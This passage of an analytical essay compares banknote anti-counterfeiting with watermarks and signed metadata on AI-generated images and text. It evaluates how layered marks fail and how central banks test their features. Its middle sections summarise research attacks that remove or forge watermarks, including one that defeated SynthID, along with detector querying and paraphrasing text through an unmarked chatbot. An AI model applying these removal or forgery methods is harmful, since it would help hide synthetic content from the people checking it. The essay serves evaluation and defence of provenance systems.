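Suppose that signed metadata survives sharing 10 percent of the time and a watermark 95 percent of the time. If the losses are independent, a copy loses both marks 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5 percent of the time. Adding the watermark to the metadata therefore reduces the share of copies with no mark from 90 percent to 4.5 percent. Adding the metadata to the watermark reduces it only from 5 percent to 4.5 percent, a difference of one copy in 200.

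Even this gain depends on the losses being independent, which they probably aren't. The chance of losing both marks is the chance of losing the watermark multiplied by the chance that the metadata is also missing in those cases. Any processing harsh enough to destroy a watermark has probably also created a new file, and the metadata rarely survives that. If it never does, a copy loses both marks 5 percent of the time, the same rate as for the watermark alone. The metadata then identifies no copies that have lost their watermark, though it still provides a fuller and more secure record on the copies that keep it.

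A third layer has the same problem. Suppose a fingerprint database fails to match 10 percent of copies. If the three methods failed independently, only 0.45 percent of copies would escape all of them. But if 3 percent of copies go through an edit that defeats all three, the failure rate can't fall below 3 percent, however well the methods work on the rest.

AI editing is a likely cause of such shared failures. Diffusion models, which most image generators use, can redraw a picture instead of changing a few pixels. This creates a new file with new pixels, so a user who only wants a different background may remove the metadata and weaken the watermark in a single edit. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends using such editing as a stress test for any signal hidden in the content. It also favours combining watermarks with signed metadata, as long as the combined system's possible failures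 are disclosed.

The table shows which events are likely to affect several layers at once.

| Event | Signed metadata | Watermark | Provider's fingerprint database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website strips metadata | Lost | Survives | Still matches |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives | Usually matches |
| An AI tool redraws the picture | Lost unless the tool preserves it | May be lost | May fail to match |
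| The provider's database goes offline | Still readable in the file | Readable, but any link to a fuller record fails | Unavailable |
| The user runs an open-weight model without the marking step | Never added | Never added | No entry |

Probabilities of accidental loss are also a poor guide to deliberate removal. Someone who knows about both marks can take a screenshot to get rid of the metadata and then run a tool against the watermark. The extra layer adds only one step for the attacker, and here that step is trivial. Young and colleagues compare metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, alone and in combination. They credit metadata plus a watermark with resisting forgery and removal by online platforms, but they don't credit any combination, even all three together, with resisting deliberate removal.

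### Any mark or every mark

Using several kinds of mark helps banknotes more than AI content because checkers combine the results differently. A sorting machine can reject a note that fails any one test, so a forger has to reproduce every feature the machine checks. A checker of AI content usually has to accept any one mark as sufficient, because many copies have lost the others. Someone hiding the origin of a synthetic picture must then remove every mark, but someone can make a real photograph look synthetic by forging only one.

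Suppose a forger can fake each of two marks 10 percent of the time, independently. If either mark is enough, the forger succeeds 19 percent of the time. If the checker requires both, that falls to 1 percent. But with the survival rates above, only 9.5 percent of properly marked copies would still have both marks, so the checker would miss more than 90 percent of them. Accepting either mark also increases false alarms, since two detectors with independent false positive rates of 0.1 percent have a combined rate of almost 0.2 percent.

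Where forgery is a concern, *SynthID-Image* suggests accepting a picture as Google's only if it has the right payload and also matches a stored fingerprint. Watermark detectors are more likely to miss a marked picture, while fingerprint searches are more likely to report a false match, especially as the database grows. If each stored fingerprint had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching an unrelated picture, a database of 100 million would produce a false match for nearly 10 percent of unrelated pictures. A company may therefore have to delete old fingerprints, and the combined test would then reject the genuine pictures they came from.

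### When the layers disagree

Sometimes both marks survive but point to different conclusions. *Authenticated Contradictions* stresses that a manifest claiming human authorship can be cryptographically valid even if an AI model generated the pixels. If such a picture also contained an AI company's watermark, the signature check and the watermark check would both succeed, and both would be working correctly.

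An attacker could produce this conflict by stripping the original manifest and signing the picture again with false assertions. It could also arise innocently, for example if a photographer used AI to remove a lamp post and then exported the picture through a program that recorded only the camera as its source.

Young and colleagues identified 60 combinations of results that a checker might get if a provider used metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint together and linked all three to a database of manifests, allowing for attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the provider had signed. In those 20, either the manifest in the file is valid and its hash matches, or the manifest is missing but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches.

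The second route works only when a website has removed the manifest but left the picture data unchanged, because otherwise the hash won't match. If the website also compressed the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but Young and colleagues treat a result without a matching hash as low confidence. A matching fingerprint doesn't raise the confidence, because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. They suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators. The EU code is more open, requiring public detectors for image watermarks as well as for metadata.

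The order of the checks matters too. In the procedure that Young and colleagues propose, a checker that finds a valid manifest with a matching hash can stop without looking for a watermark. That is reasonable in the case they analyse, where a trusted provider generated and signed the picture on its own secure servers. But if the signature came from a camera or a home computer, a checker that stops there would miss the contradiction that *Authenticated Contradictions* describes, in which a supposed photograph has a valid signature and an AI watermark. Looking for a watermark even when the signature is valid can reveal this contradiction, but not if the attacker removed the watermark before signing.

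## Test the marks against removal and forgery

Extra marks add little if an attacker can easily remove or forge all of them. For the same reason, central banks try to counterfeit a security feature before they adopt it, a practice they call adversarial analysis.

### How central banks counterfeit their own notes

In *Countering Counterfeiting*, Reid describes the analyst's job as playing the counterfeiter by making simulated fakes in a laboratory. Analysts can't watch real counterfeiters at work, but they can examine their fakes to see which materials and techniques they used.

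Some central banks share a laboratory for testing how well banknotes resist copying, the Reproduction Research Centre. It dates from 1989 and has been in Spain since 2026, according to Banco de España's *Reproduction Research Centre (RRC)*. Central Banking's *To play the counterfeiter* describes the centre when it was in Copenhagen, where three technicians looked after equipment and materials that anyone could buy. Each member bank used it for two or three weeks a year. The Bank of England tested every feature of its new polymer notes there before approving the final design. Victoria Cleland, then its chief cashier, wanted to know how long a copy would take to make, what it would cost, what equipment it would need and how authentic it would look. Companies that sell security features usually take no part in the tests, although their customers may tell them the results. The work is fairly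 cheap. In 2012 the Federal Reserve spent $41,000 on the centre, about 1 percent of its budget for research on deterring counterfeits.

In *Designing better banknotes*, Firth and Balodis explain that the Bank of Canada grades its simulated fakes by how much money a counterfeiter would need to get started, how fast the operation could then produce notes, and how good the notes would be. Level-one counterfeits are cheap and quick to make but mostly crude. Level-two counterfeits take more money and time and are often more convincing. Level-three counterfeits need specialised equipment and materials and are slow to make, but they are often the best.

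The bank then checks whether people can spot the fakes. In its tests, each participant judged 300 samples, a fifth of them counterfeit, as quickly and accurately as possible. The bank subtracted the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections, so a participant who distrusted everything would not score well. It also compared trained and untrained participants, because a feature that works only after training is of little use to the public. In circulation, fewer than 0.005 percent of notes were counterfeit, so participants met fakes at least 4,000 times as often as a shopper would. The tests therefore can't predict how many fakes will get through in shops. But for notes already in use, their ranking of security features agreed with experience, and the design that performed best became Canada's polymer series of 2011.

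Adversarial analysis thus shows a central bank how good an imitation a particular class of counterfeiter can make, and at what cost, rather than just giving a pass or a fail. At first, banks could not easily compare their results. *‘Four Nations’ Common Adversarial Analysis Assessment Methodology*, by Surrency, Lamothe and colleagues, reports that five central banks, including the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, each used their own methods and criteria until they began work on a common system in 2015.

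A good test result also holds only for a limited time. The Banque de France estimates that its own experts are six months to two years ahead of real counterfeiters, which is much shorter than the time a series of notes usually stays in use.

### What everyday edits do to a watermark

Tests of AI marks concentrate on watermarks, because anyone can already strip signed metadata with ordinary software. Google's own paper, *SynthID-Image*, compares SynthID-O, the version for outside partners, with seven versions of other watermarks. The researchers marked 10,000 photographs with each watermark and applied 30 kinds of edit, such as crops, rotations, compression and colour filters. They then counted how many marked images each decoder still recognised, with the threshold set for an average false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

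With every edit at its harshest setting, SynthID-O had a true positive rate of 99.72 percent. The next best was WAM, a watermark from Meta, with 83.37 percent. When the researchers combined several edits, also at the harshest settings, the rates were 98.06 and 55.96 percent. The gap was smaller at randomly chosen, and so generally milder, strengths, where the overall rates were 99.98 and 90.62 percent.

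The hidden message held up less well than the basic signal. After the harshest combinations, SynthID-O's decoder read 89.46 percent of the message's 136 bits correctly and got about 14 wrong.

A watermark can also survive by being easier to see. StegaStamp, an older design, remained detectable in every image after the harshest noise, but human raters found more visible flaws in its images than in those of any other method. They found the fewest in SynthID-O's. Google's watermark did quite well in this comparison, but Google chose the edits and their strengths, and it trained SynthID to survive edits of this sort. Central banks usually keep suppliers out of the equivalent tests of banknotes.

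More importantly, the 30 edits represent changes made by people who don't care about the watermark. Someone who wants to remove it will look for the edits it survives worst. *SynthID-Image* says that perfect security is impossible and aims to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. Google keeps the encoder and decoder secret and can limit how often anyone queries the detector. The EU code's requirement for free public detectors makes this defence harder, because an attacker can submit one altered version after another until the detector no longer finds the mark.

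### Deliberate removal

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARKNULL*, tested an attack on nine image watermarks, using 100 images for each. They assumed the attacker has the marked picture and a publicly available image model, but doesn't know which watermark the picture carries and can't query its detector. Eight of the watermarks carry a message. On average, decoders read 99.81 percent of the message bits correctly before the attack and 53.14 percent afterwards, when guessing would get 50 percent. For the ninth, Tree-Ring, the true positive rate fell from 100 to 43 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

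The average makes the attack look slightly more successful than it was. For two of the watermarks, the decoder got only about 42 percent of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. Cao and colleagues point out, in their tests on video, that a score well below 50 percent means the signal is still there in reverse, so a defender could flip the bits. If the average counts distance from 50 percent in either direction, it comes to about 57 percent. For VINE, the most resistant watermark, the decoder still got 65 percent of the bits right. The message would be unreadable, but a checker might still recognise the mark. If a mark had 100 bits and the checker knew what they should be, an unmarked picture would match 65 or more only about twice in 1,000 tries.

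Cao and colleagues also attacked SynthID, using 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 and asking Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether each one still had the watermark. Their attack succeeded on all 20, as did seven of the eight other attacks they tried. The eighth failed every time, but it was a weak type of attack that Google says it specifically tested against, so *SynthID-Image*'s account of the watermark's defences seems accurate but limited.

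Twenty pictures is a small sample. An attack that works 86 percent of the time would succeed on all 20 about 5 percent of the time, so the true success rate could be well below 100 percent. Gemini's answer is also less informative than the decoder's score would be. Still, even an 86 percent success rate would be far higher than the 0.28 percent of images that SynthID-O missed after everyday edits.

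The attack alters the image. At a mild setting that still defeated SynthID, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely the pixels match the original, was 25.4 decibels. That corresponds to a typical error of about 14 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. On a combined score of several quality measures, the attack averaged 3.93 across the nine watermarks, compared with 3.78 for the best earlier attack and 1.58 for the worst.

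*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) assumes a much less skilled attacker, an ordinary internet user with freely available watermarking software. It tests whether adding a second watermark to a picture damages the first. The attacker doesn't need to know which watermark is already there, because a simple classifier identified it correctly for 95 percent of pictures like those it had trained on, and for 88 percent of pictures from a second collection. The table shows how many pictures from the second collection still had a detectable original watermark after the attack, at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

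| Original watermark | Still detected | Message bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 3% | 51% |
| Stable Signature | 4% | 54% |
| Video Seal | 5% | 52% |
| StegaStamp | 22% | 59% |
| Tree-Ring | 28% | No message |
| ZoDiac | 46% | No message |
| WAM | 86% | 71% |
| RoSteALS | 99% | 75% |

After the attack, the RoSteALS and WAM marks were still detectable in most pictures, but too many bits were wrong for a checker to recover their messages. The attack removed several other marks at least as well as the strongest earlier attacks did, with less than half the visual damage.

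Resistance to everyday edits is a poor guide to these results. In Google's tests, two versions of Video Seal kept about 61 and 77 percent of their marks after the harshest edits, and StegaStamp kept about 67 percent. In these results, by contrast, Video Seal did far worse than StegaStamp. The two studies used different pictures and false positive rates, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who relied only on tests of everyday edits could easily choose the wrong watermark.

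The second watermark also leaves the attacker's own message in the picture, usually with every bit readable. The attack therefore removes the first mark and adds a false claim of origin, so a checker who finds the new mark may credit the picture to the attacker.

### Removal against forgery

A watermark that is hard to remove may be easy to forge. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in watermarks for image generators that build a picture from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. The researchers tested four schemes, mostly against attackers who had neither the checker's software nor the secret settings.

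Attackers could remove the marks made by three of the schemes, IndexMark, WMAR and ClusterMark. One attack cut the true positive rate for IndexMark from 100 to 3 percent, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, but it reduced image quality considerably, with a typical pixel error of about 24 on a scale of 255. A gentler attack, with an error of about 16, left 35 percent of the marks detectable. ClusterMark's marks were generally harder to remove. Forgery failed against all three schemes unless the attacker had an exact copy of the component that the checker uses to turn pixels back into tokens, and it sometimes failed even then.

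BitMark had the opposite weakness. No removal attack by an outsider brought its true positive rate below 88 percent. An attacker who knew the checker's software and the watermark's settings could bring it to zero with almost no visible change. Outsiders could, however, put a false BitMark on real photographs. The detector accepted 72 to 91 percent of these forgeries, depending on how much the attacker changed the picture (the typical pixel error ranged from about 3 to 8). The attacker had to query the detector to find settings that worked, but could then reuse them on any number of photographs without querying it again.

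BitMark's purpose explains some of this. AI companies want to keep synthetic pictures out of their training data, and BitMark's signal persists faintly in the output of models trained on marked pictures. To detect that signal, a checker has to accept weak evidence, which also lets forgeries through. Müller and colleagues point out that photographers might want to forge the mark so that AI companies would mistake their real photographs for synthetic ones and leave them out of training.

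*Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with most detectors, which reduce a picture to one score and compare it with a threshold. Because removal lowers the score and forgery raises it, a higher threshold stops some forgeries but makes removal easier, and a lower one does the reverse. The paper's own watermark uses a richer measurement to tell removal from forgery. Across 12 attacks, it verified ownership correctly 98.43 percent of the time. However, the person checking needs the owner's private key, so the method suits a copyright dispute better than a picture of unknown origin. Like Google's results, these come from the watermark's designers.

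*SynthID-Image* describes another defence against forgery. Google makes each watermark depend on the picture it marks, so an attacker can't simply copy the watermark from one picture to another. Banknotes have no comparable defence, since a genuine security thread works in any sheet of paper.

### The impossibility argument

Each of these studies tested particular watermarks, so a better one might have survived. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) argues that, under two assumptions, an attacker with limited computing power can remove any watermark without significantly reducing the content's quality. The argument applies to both text and images, and it holds even if the attacker has no access to the detector and doesn't know how the watermark works.

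The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed output is still as good a response to the original prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving the output's quality, and that a long enough series of them can lead from any good response to practically any other.

Suppose an attacker keeps making such changes and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the output is close to a random choice from all the good responses, and it no longer depends on the marked original or on the watermark's secret key. A usable detector must rarely report a mark in content unrelated to its key, so it will rarely report one in this output.

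If the false positive rate is *ε* and the result differs from a truly random choice by at most *δ*, the detector finds the mark with a probability of at most *ε* + *δ*. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a *δ* of 1 percent, the limit is 1.1 percent. A designer could raise this limit by accepting more false positives, but a detector that often reports marks in unmarked content is useless.

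Both assumptions are open to challenge. The first has some support, because judging a picture is usually easier than making one, and AI models are getting better at judging. The second is less certain. A short factual answer may have only a few good versions, with no path of small changes between them. An attacker may also need one particular picture, such as a recognisable politician in a specific room. "As good a response to the prompt" is then too loose a standard. The attacker has to stay within a much smaller set of acceptable pictures, where the argument may not apply.

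The argument also gives little indication of what an attack would cost. It shows that enough changes will remove the watermark, but the number depends on the content and on how well the attacker chooses them. If each change and quality check cost one cent, 100 of them would cost $1 and 100,000 would cost $1,000. Hardly anyone would be deterred by $1, while $1,000 would deter most people altering a holiday picture but very few trying to influence an election. The argument also doesn't rule out a weaker watermark that survives a defined list of edits, which is what Google's 99.72 percent measures.

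### Text

People rewrite text far more often than they redraw photographs. A student who paraphrases a chatbot's answer, an editor who shortens a draft, or a translator who changes every word may remove a watermark without knowing it was there. A test of text watermarks therefore has to include ordinary rewriting as well as attacks.

Changing words quickly weakens the evidence from the one-round tournament described earlier. In 200 marked words, a checker should find about 131 ones, compared with 100 in unmarked text. If each word's score also depends on the four words before it, changing one word can spoil up to five scores. Changing 10 percent of the words at random leaves only 59 percent (0.9^5) of the scores intact. The expected number of ones then falls to about 118, which unmarked text reaches about 0.7 percent of the time. Changing 20 percent lowers it to 110, which unmarked text reaches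 about 9 percent of the time.

Longer text partly compensates for this. If 20 percent of the words in a 2,000-word text are changed, the checker should still find about 1,102 ones instead of the 1,000 expected in unmarked text. Unmarked text would reach that count only about three times in a million. A watermark could therefore survive in a lightly edited report but not in an email edited to the same degree.

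Deliberate attacks are more thorough. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack on three published text watermarks and removed all of them with only minor loss of quality. Many people who want to hide a chatbot's involvement won't need such an elaborate attack, because they can ask another chatbot that doesn't watermark its output to rephrase the text.

A watermark that survives light editing can also help a forger. Someone could delete the word "not" from a watermarked paragraph written by Claude, for example. A checker would still find the watermark and correctly conclude that Claude had been involved, even though the paragraph now meant the opposite of what Claude wrote. The watermark alone would not reveal the change, but a provider's log could if it held the original text.

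### What removal costs an attacker

A security feature can work by making copying unprofitable, even if copying is still possible. Suppose a counterfeiter spends *F* to set up and *m* on each note, makes *n* notes of face value *v*, and manages to pass a share *s* of them. The profit is *n*(*sv* − *m*) − *F*. With a set-up cost of $300, materials at $1 per note and a success rate of 50 percent, the counterfeiter has to make 34 $20 notes to cover the costs. If a new feature raises the cost of materials to $4 per note and lowers the success rate to 25 percent, the number rises to 300, and each attempt to pass one carries a risk of arrest.

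All of these quantities favour the attacker more for watermarks than for banknotes. The set-up cost falls mainly on whoever first writes a removal tool, since everyone else can copy it or pay for it as a service. A faster version of Cao and colleagues' attack takes half a second per picture on a data-centre chip. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, each picture costs about 0.03 cents. No face value limits what the attacker can gain, and one picture may be enough to gain it.

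What remains is the loss of quality, and the usual measures probably exaggerate how much that costs an attacker. They compare the attacked picture with the marked original, which the victim never sees. A cashier can hold a suspect note next to a genuine one, but someone looking at a fake on a phone has nothing to compare it with and expects some compression anyway. The Bank of Canada's method would give a better answer. Researchers could mix attacked pictures with untouched ones and ask people which look wrong. Google already does something similar to check that SynthID is invisible. (Removal may still leave traces that a forensic laboratory can find.)

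On this evidence, even an image watermark as sturdy as SynthID stops only opportunists and the petty criminals who don't look for a removal tool. A text watermark stops even fewer people, because rewording the text may be enough to defeat it.

Central banks have also seen attacks become much easier. In 1995, fewer than 20 percent of the counterfeiting operations that US authorities shut down used digital equipment. By the 2001 fiscal year, the share was 93 percent, according to the National Research Council, because scanners and inkjet printers had replaced skills that once took years to learn. But counterfeiters still had to print each note and persuade somebody to take it. Repeating a successful attack on the watermarks in AI-generated content takes no comparable effort, so making the first one harder is not enough.

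For signatures on genuine content, it may be enough to make forgers keep repeating their work. A forger who extracts a key from a camera has to extract another once the manufacturer revokes the first, just as a counterfeiter has to start again when a central bank changes its notes.

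## Build marking into the tools that make content

Central banks have also worked on the copying equipment. According to the National Research Council, the US government began this in the 1860s by choosing intaglio printing, which few people had the presses to imitate. Scanners and inkjet printers later put good copying equipment in millions of homes, so central banks needed the manufacturers' help.

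### From photocopiers to Photoshop

Colour photocopiers were the first target. In the early 1990s, the central banks of the Group of Ten (G10) set up a group to study copiers and scanners, as Mitchell recounts in *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*. From about 1996, banknotes began to carry the EURion constellation, the pattern of small rings that Dennett took as his model. Central banks never announced it, but Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found it in 2002 while experimenting with a copier that would not reproduce banknotes. On the $20 note of the time, the rings were the zeros in the tiny yellow "20"s on the back, according to Princeton CITP's *Photoshop and Currency*.

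Home computers were harder to deal with because the scanner, the editing program and the printer might come from three different companies. In May 2000 the G10 governors authorised a group of central banks to develop a system against counterfeiting by PC. In the Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000), they also called on the industry to support it.

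The central bank governors had no power to order companies to adopt the Counterfeit Deterrence System, but by March 2004 several leading makers of hardware and software had done so voluntarily, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed the system, had 27 members then and now lists 36.

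Before that announcement, Adobe had already put the system in Photoshop CS, released in autumn 2003, without telling customers. The central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise it, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters*. A Federal Reserve spokeswoman declined to say how many companies used it, citing confidentiality agreements. *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security* (Murdoch and Laurie, 2004) also lists Paint Shop Pro, HP's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software.

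Photoshop users noticed in January 2004, and Adobe's project manager warned the Bank of Canada that the expected outcry had begun. Foster (2004) told colleagues in an internal Federal Reserve email, *Cat's out of the bag*, that events were unfolding much as the central banks had anticipated.

### A sealed detector

Digimarc, an American watermarking company, wrote the detector. The central banks gave it to companies for free, as compiled code that they could build into their products but not read. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at Cambridge, therefore studied it by automatically generating test images and seeing which ones Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro would open.

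The programs detect a Digimarc watermark that central banks embed in the artwork of the note, and do not rely on EURion. In Murdoch's tests, reported in *Software Detection of Currency* (2004), they opened one part of a £10 note that contained every known instance of the rings, but blocked a nearly identical part even after he had blanked the rings out. The smallest squares he found that triggered a refusal covered about 1.5 percent of his scan of a £20 note.

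Ordinary pictures opened quickly, and unaltered banknotes quickly produced an error message, but borderline images took a few seconds longer. Murdoch inferred that the detector runs a series of tests and keeps a cumulative score. The program blocks the picture if the score rises above an upper limit and opens it if the score falls below a lower limit. Anything in between goes on to a slower and presumably more accurate test.

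Murdoch could not get the detector to block anything that wasn't a banknote. Adobe said it had rejected earlier versions because they had too many false positives. If Photoshop users open a billion pictures a year, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the rate Google used in its tests of SynthID, would block a million pictures that weren't banknotes. A tool that stops people working needs a far lower false positive rate than one that only informs them. Because adoption was voluntary, Adobe could hold out for a detector that avoided blocking ordinary photos, even if it missed some banknotes.

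The two programs shared the code, so they made the same mistakes on the same images. A picture that got past one would presumably get past the other.

The arrangement has lasted, and Mitchell reports that Digimarc's current contract with the central banks runs from January 2023 to the end of 2029. However, Digimarc (2026) attributes a fall in its service revenue, from $16.0 million in 2024 to $14.1 million in 2025, to a central bank budget that was $1.8 million lower.

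### Why manufacturers could agree

A few companies supplied most of the scanners, printers and editing programs that a casual counterfeiter was likely to own, so the central banks could negotiate with each company separately. The companies also had only one counterpart, because the central banks acted together. If each central bank had brought its own detector, Adobe would have had to test and maintain dozens of them.

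The detector also had a narrow target. A banknote comes in a few designs that change every decade or so, and its issuer controls all of the artwork. The detector only has to find a signal that the issuer put in the design. It doesn't have to determine what a picture means or whether its maker intends to deceive anyone.

Few customers lost anything they were entitled to. As Princeton CITP notes, US law already required pictures of dollars to be one-sided and substantially different in size from real notes, and required people to destroy all copies, including computer files, after their final use. Adobe could also tell customers that they benefited. Its draft reply to the complaints, included in Foster's email, compares a counterfeit note to a hot potato because whoever holds it last bears the loss.

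The companies could do this without trusting or waiting for one another. A scanner with the detector blocks banknote copying from the day someone plugs it in, even if no other scanner has one.

### The objections of 2004

Photoshop's block on banknote images also stopped some lawful work. Jason Sheldon, a British graphic designer, had written permission from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes for his clients, but Photoshop blocked him. According to The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004), Adobe's support staff told him to ask the Bank for special notes that Photoshop would accept, but the Bank had never heard of them. In a draft reply, Adobe admitted that the system blocked people from scanning their own banknotes even for legal purposes, and left it to each central bank to supply usable images.

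Other customers worried about what Adobe might block next, such as copyrighted or sexually explicit pictures. The secrecy made this worry harder to dismiss. Network World's *No can scan* objected that Adobe had apparently shipped someone else's code without inspecting it. The CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* says independent testers have since confirmed the system does not affect privacy. That addresses the fear of tracking but not of wider blocking, which depends on what governments ask for later.

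Security researchers were more concerned about plans to make the system compulsory. The European Central Bank wanted EU rules that would require makers and importers of computer hardware and software to include it, The Irish Times reported in *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*. One proposal, which Murdoch and Laurie quote, covered any product "capable of capturing images or transferring images into, or out of, computer systems" for the purposes of counterfeiting. Princeton CITP pointed out that the internet itself can transfer images into and out of computers. Murdoch and Laurie asked whether the rule would extend to the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system.

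Free software posed a problem that no wording of the law could fix. Its licences often require developers to publish the source code, but the central banks wanted to keep the detector's code secret. Anyone who has the source code can also delete the detector. EDRi's *EU prepares ban on banknote forgery software* (2004) quotes the journalist Declan McCullagh as saying that the plan assumed that users can't modify their own software and that the vendor is subject to European law. Neither is generally true of open-source programs. Murdoch and Laurie conceded that this might not matter if the aim was only to stop casual counterfeiters.

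### What a leaky barrier achieves

The realistic aim of building blocks against copying banknotes into equipment was always to deter casual counterfeiters. The National Research Council says that such blocks "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but will not stop a determined hacker, and warns that a badly made one could seriously disrupt the equipment. An error message may well stop a teenager from trying to copy money on a home printer, especially if it links to a website about the relevant laws.

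Nobody has measured the effect well. Digitally produced notes grew from less than 1 percent of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 to 54 percent in 2005, about two years after Adobe added the system to Photoshop. But many people still had older equipment, and nobody can know how many more fakes counterfeiters would have printed without the system. The council bases its confidence on a plausible judgement about how casual offenders behave.

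The central banks can tolerate this uncertainty because little depends on the detector alone. Someone who gets around it still has to print a convincing note and pass it to a cashier. The CBCDG describes the system as one layer among several.

### Generators that mark their output

Photoshop's detector reads a mark that the central bank has already put on the banknote, whereas an AI company builds its generator to add the mark. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all use versions of SynthID, and Nvidia adopted it in 2025 for video from its Cosmos models. Adobe attaches Content Credentials to pictures from Firefly.

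These services add the mark automatically, and it does not stop anyone from finishing lawful work. In this respect, marking is easier to accept than the Counterfeit Deterrence System was. A company can also tolerate a higher rate of false positives when the result is a notice rather than a refusal, although a wrong notice can still damage a photographer's reputation.

A watermark that rival companies share has the same advantages and weaknesses as the shared module in Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro. Checkers have fewer schemes to support, and a small company can license a tested watermark instead of inventing a poor one. But an attack that removes SynthID from Google's images may well remove it from OpenAI's too, so the attack becomes more useful with each company that adopts SynthID.

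### Signing every photograph or only AI edits

Camera makers have moved more slowly. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reports that Leica and Nikon started adding support for Content Credentials in 2022 and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, but that in mid-2025 all the manufacturers were still debating how to introduce it fully. Camera makers were waiting for news publications to use the records, and publications were waiting for more cameras to produce them.

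Phone makers made different choices about what to sign. Samsung's Galaxy S25 added a record only to pictures edited with AI. Google's Pixel 10, released later that year, signs photos by default.

PetaPixel calls Samsung's approach backward, because it is very hard to prove a picture fake and much easier to prove one real. It argues that once all real photos have a record, nobody will need to identify the fakes, since people will know not to trust a picture that lacks a record. For that to work, nearly all real photos would have to be signed, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

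A better argument for Google's approach concerns the photographer. Suppose people take 1,000 photos with their phones, edit 100 of them with AI, and post them all on websites that preserve only 10 percent of the records. If the phones sign only AI edits, viewers see 10 photos with a record and 990 without, and 90 of those 990 (about 9 percent) are AI edits. If the phones sign everything, viewers see 100 photos with a record and 900 without, and 90 of those 900 (10 percent) are AI edits. Either way, a missing record is almost no evidence of whether a photo was edited with AI.

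But with Google's approach, the people who took the other 900 photos still have signed originals on their phones, which they can produce if somebody calls a picture a fake. With Samsung's approach they don't, because the Galaxy S25 signs only the pictures that AI has altered. Anyone who wants to hide such an edit can strip the record.

Samsung's choice also affects how people read the mark. If they mostly see Content Credentials on AI edits, they may start to treat any credential as a sign of AI, even one that a news publisher added to show that a photograph is real.

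Signing everything creates a record for every private snapshot, with the risks to anonymity that Kherraz and the World Privacy Forum describe, so a phone that signs by default needs to keep its owner's identity out of the signature. Signing only AI edits mostly avoids these risks.

In 2025 Digimarc, the company behind the banknote detector, released a browser extension that displays Content Credentials on web pages. PetaPixel tested it for two weeks and found it mostly useless, because hardly any photos online had credentials. The banknote detector never had this problem because central banks had put the watermark on the notes themselves, and people who wanted to copy a note brought it to the machine.

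### What marking can do in an open-weight model

The 2004 argument about free software applies more strongly to open-weight models. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can watermark every picture before the user sees it. When it publishes the model for download, users run the watermarking step themselves, as a separate piece of software. They can remove it with a small change to the program, and once one person has shared a version without it, others don't need to make the change.

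Developers have tried to close this gap by putting the watermark in the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Stable Signature, a method from Meta, does this for image generators that first compose a picture in compressed form and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. Meta's researchers retrain the decoder so that every picture it produces contains a fixed signature. Because there is no separate marking step to skip, a person who downloads the model and uses it unchanged will mark every picture without knowing it.

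That deals with opportunists, but someone more determined can replace the decoder with an unmarked one from a compatible model, or train it further until the signature fades, which costs a tiny fraction of what it took to build the model. They can also attack the images instead of the model, which worked well against Stable Signature in tests by Bulychev and colleagues.

Another weakness of a signature in the weights is that everyone who downloads the model can also apply the mark, whereas central banks never had to hand out blank watermarked paper with their banknotes. A forger can pass a real photograph through the marked decoder and get a nearly identical image with an AI watermark.

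A developer can train a language model on watermarked text until it reproduces the watermark's statistical pattern by itself. But further training on ordinary text can gradually erase the pattern, and people routinely retrain open-weight models for their own purposes, so they may remove the watermark without meaning to.

A developer also can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Even if every new model had a perfect watermark, the unmarked ones would remain, and many can already make a convincing photograph. Sheldon could have avoided the banknote detector by going back to Photoshop 7, but he didn't want to lose the newer features. Customers who want the best results from AI will similarly prefer newer models, but somebody faking a blurry picture from a security camera doesn't need the best model.

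### How large the gap is

As of late 2026, businesses routinely use open-weight models, as do hobbyists, and developers in China, Europe and the United States publish them. Much of this use is compatible with marking. A company that builds a picture service on a downloaded model can mark the images on its own servers, as Google does. The gap is private use and services that choose not to mark.

Nobody knows what share of synthetic content comes from these sources. Download counts don't measure it, because one copy of a model may produce a single picture and another a million, and a model on a private computer may leave no public record of its output.

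The share of synthetic pictures made with tools that don't mark them limits how many a watermark detector can find. If that share is *u*, and a share *r* of the marks survives until someone checks, a perfect detector finds (1 − *u*)*r* of the synthetic pictures. With *r* at 95 percent, it finds 85.5 percent of them when *u* is 10 percent and 57 percent when *u* is 40 percent.

Each new company that marks its output raises this figure for harmless pictures, but may hardly change it for deliberate deception, because deceivers who know that nine services out of ten add a watermark can use the tenth. How much marking hinders them depends on how hard the unmarked alternatives are to use, and these get easier each time someone packages an open-weight model as an app that runs with one click.

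### Looking for a bottleneck

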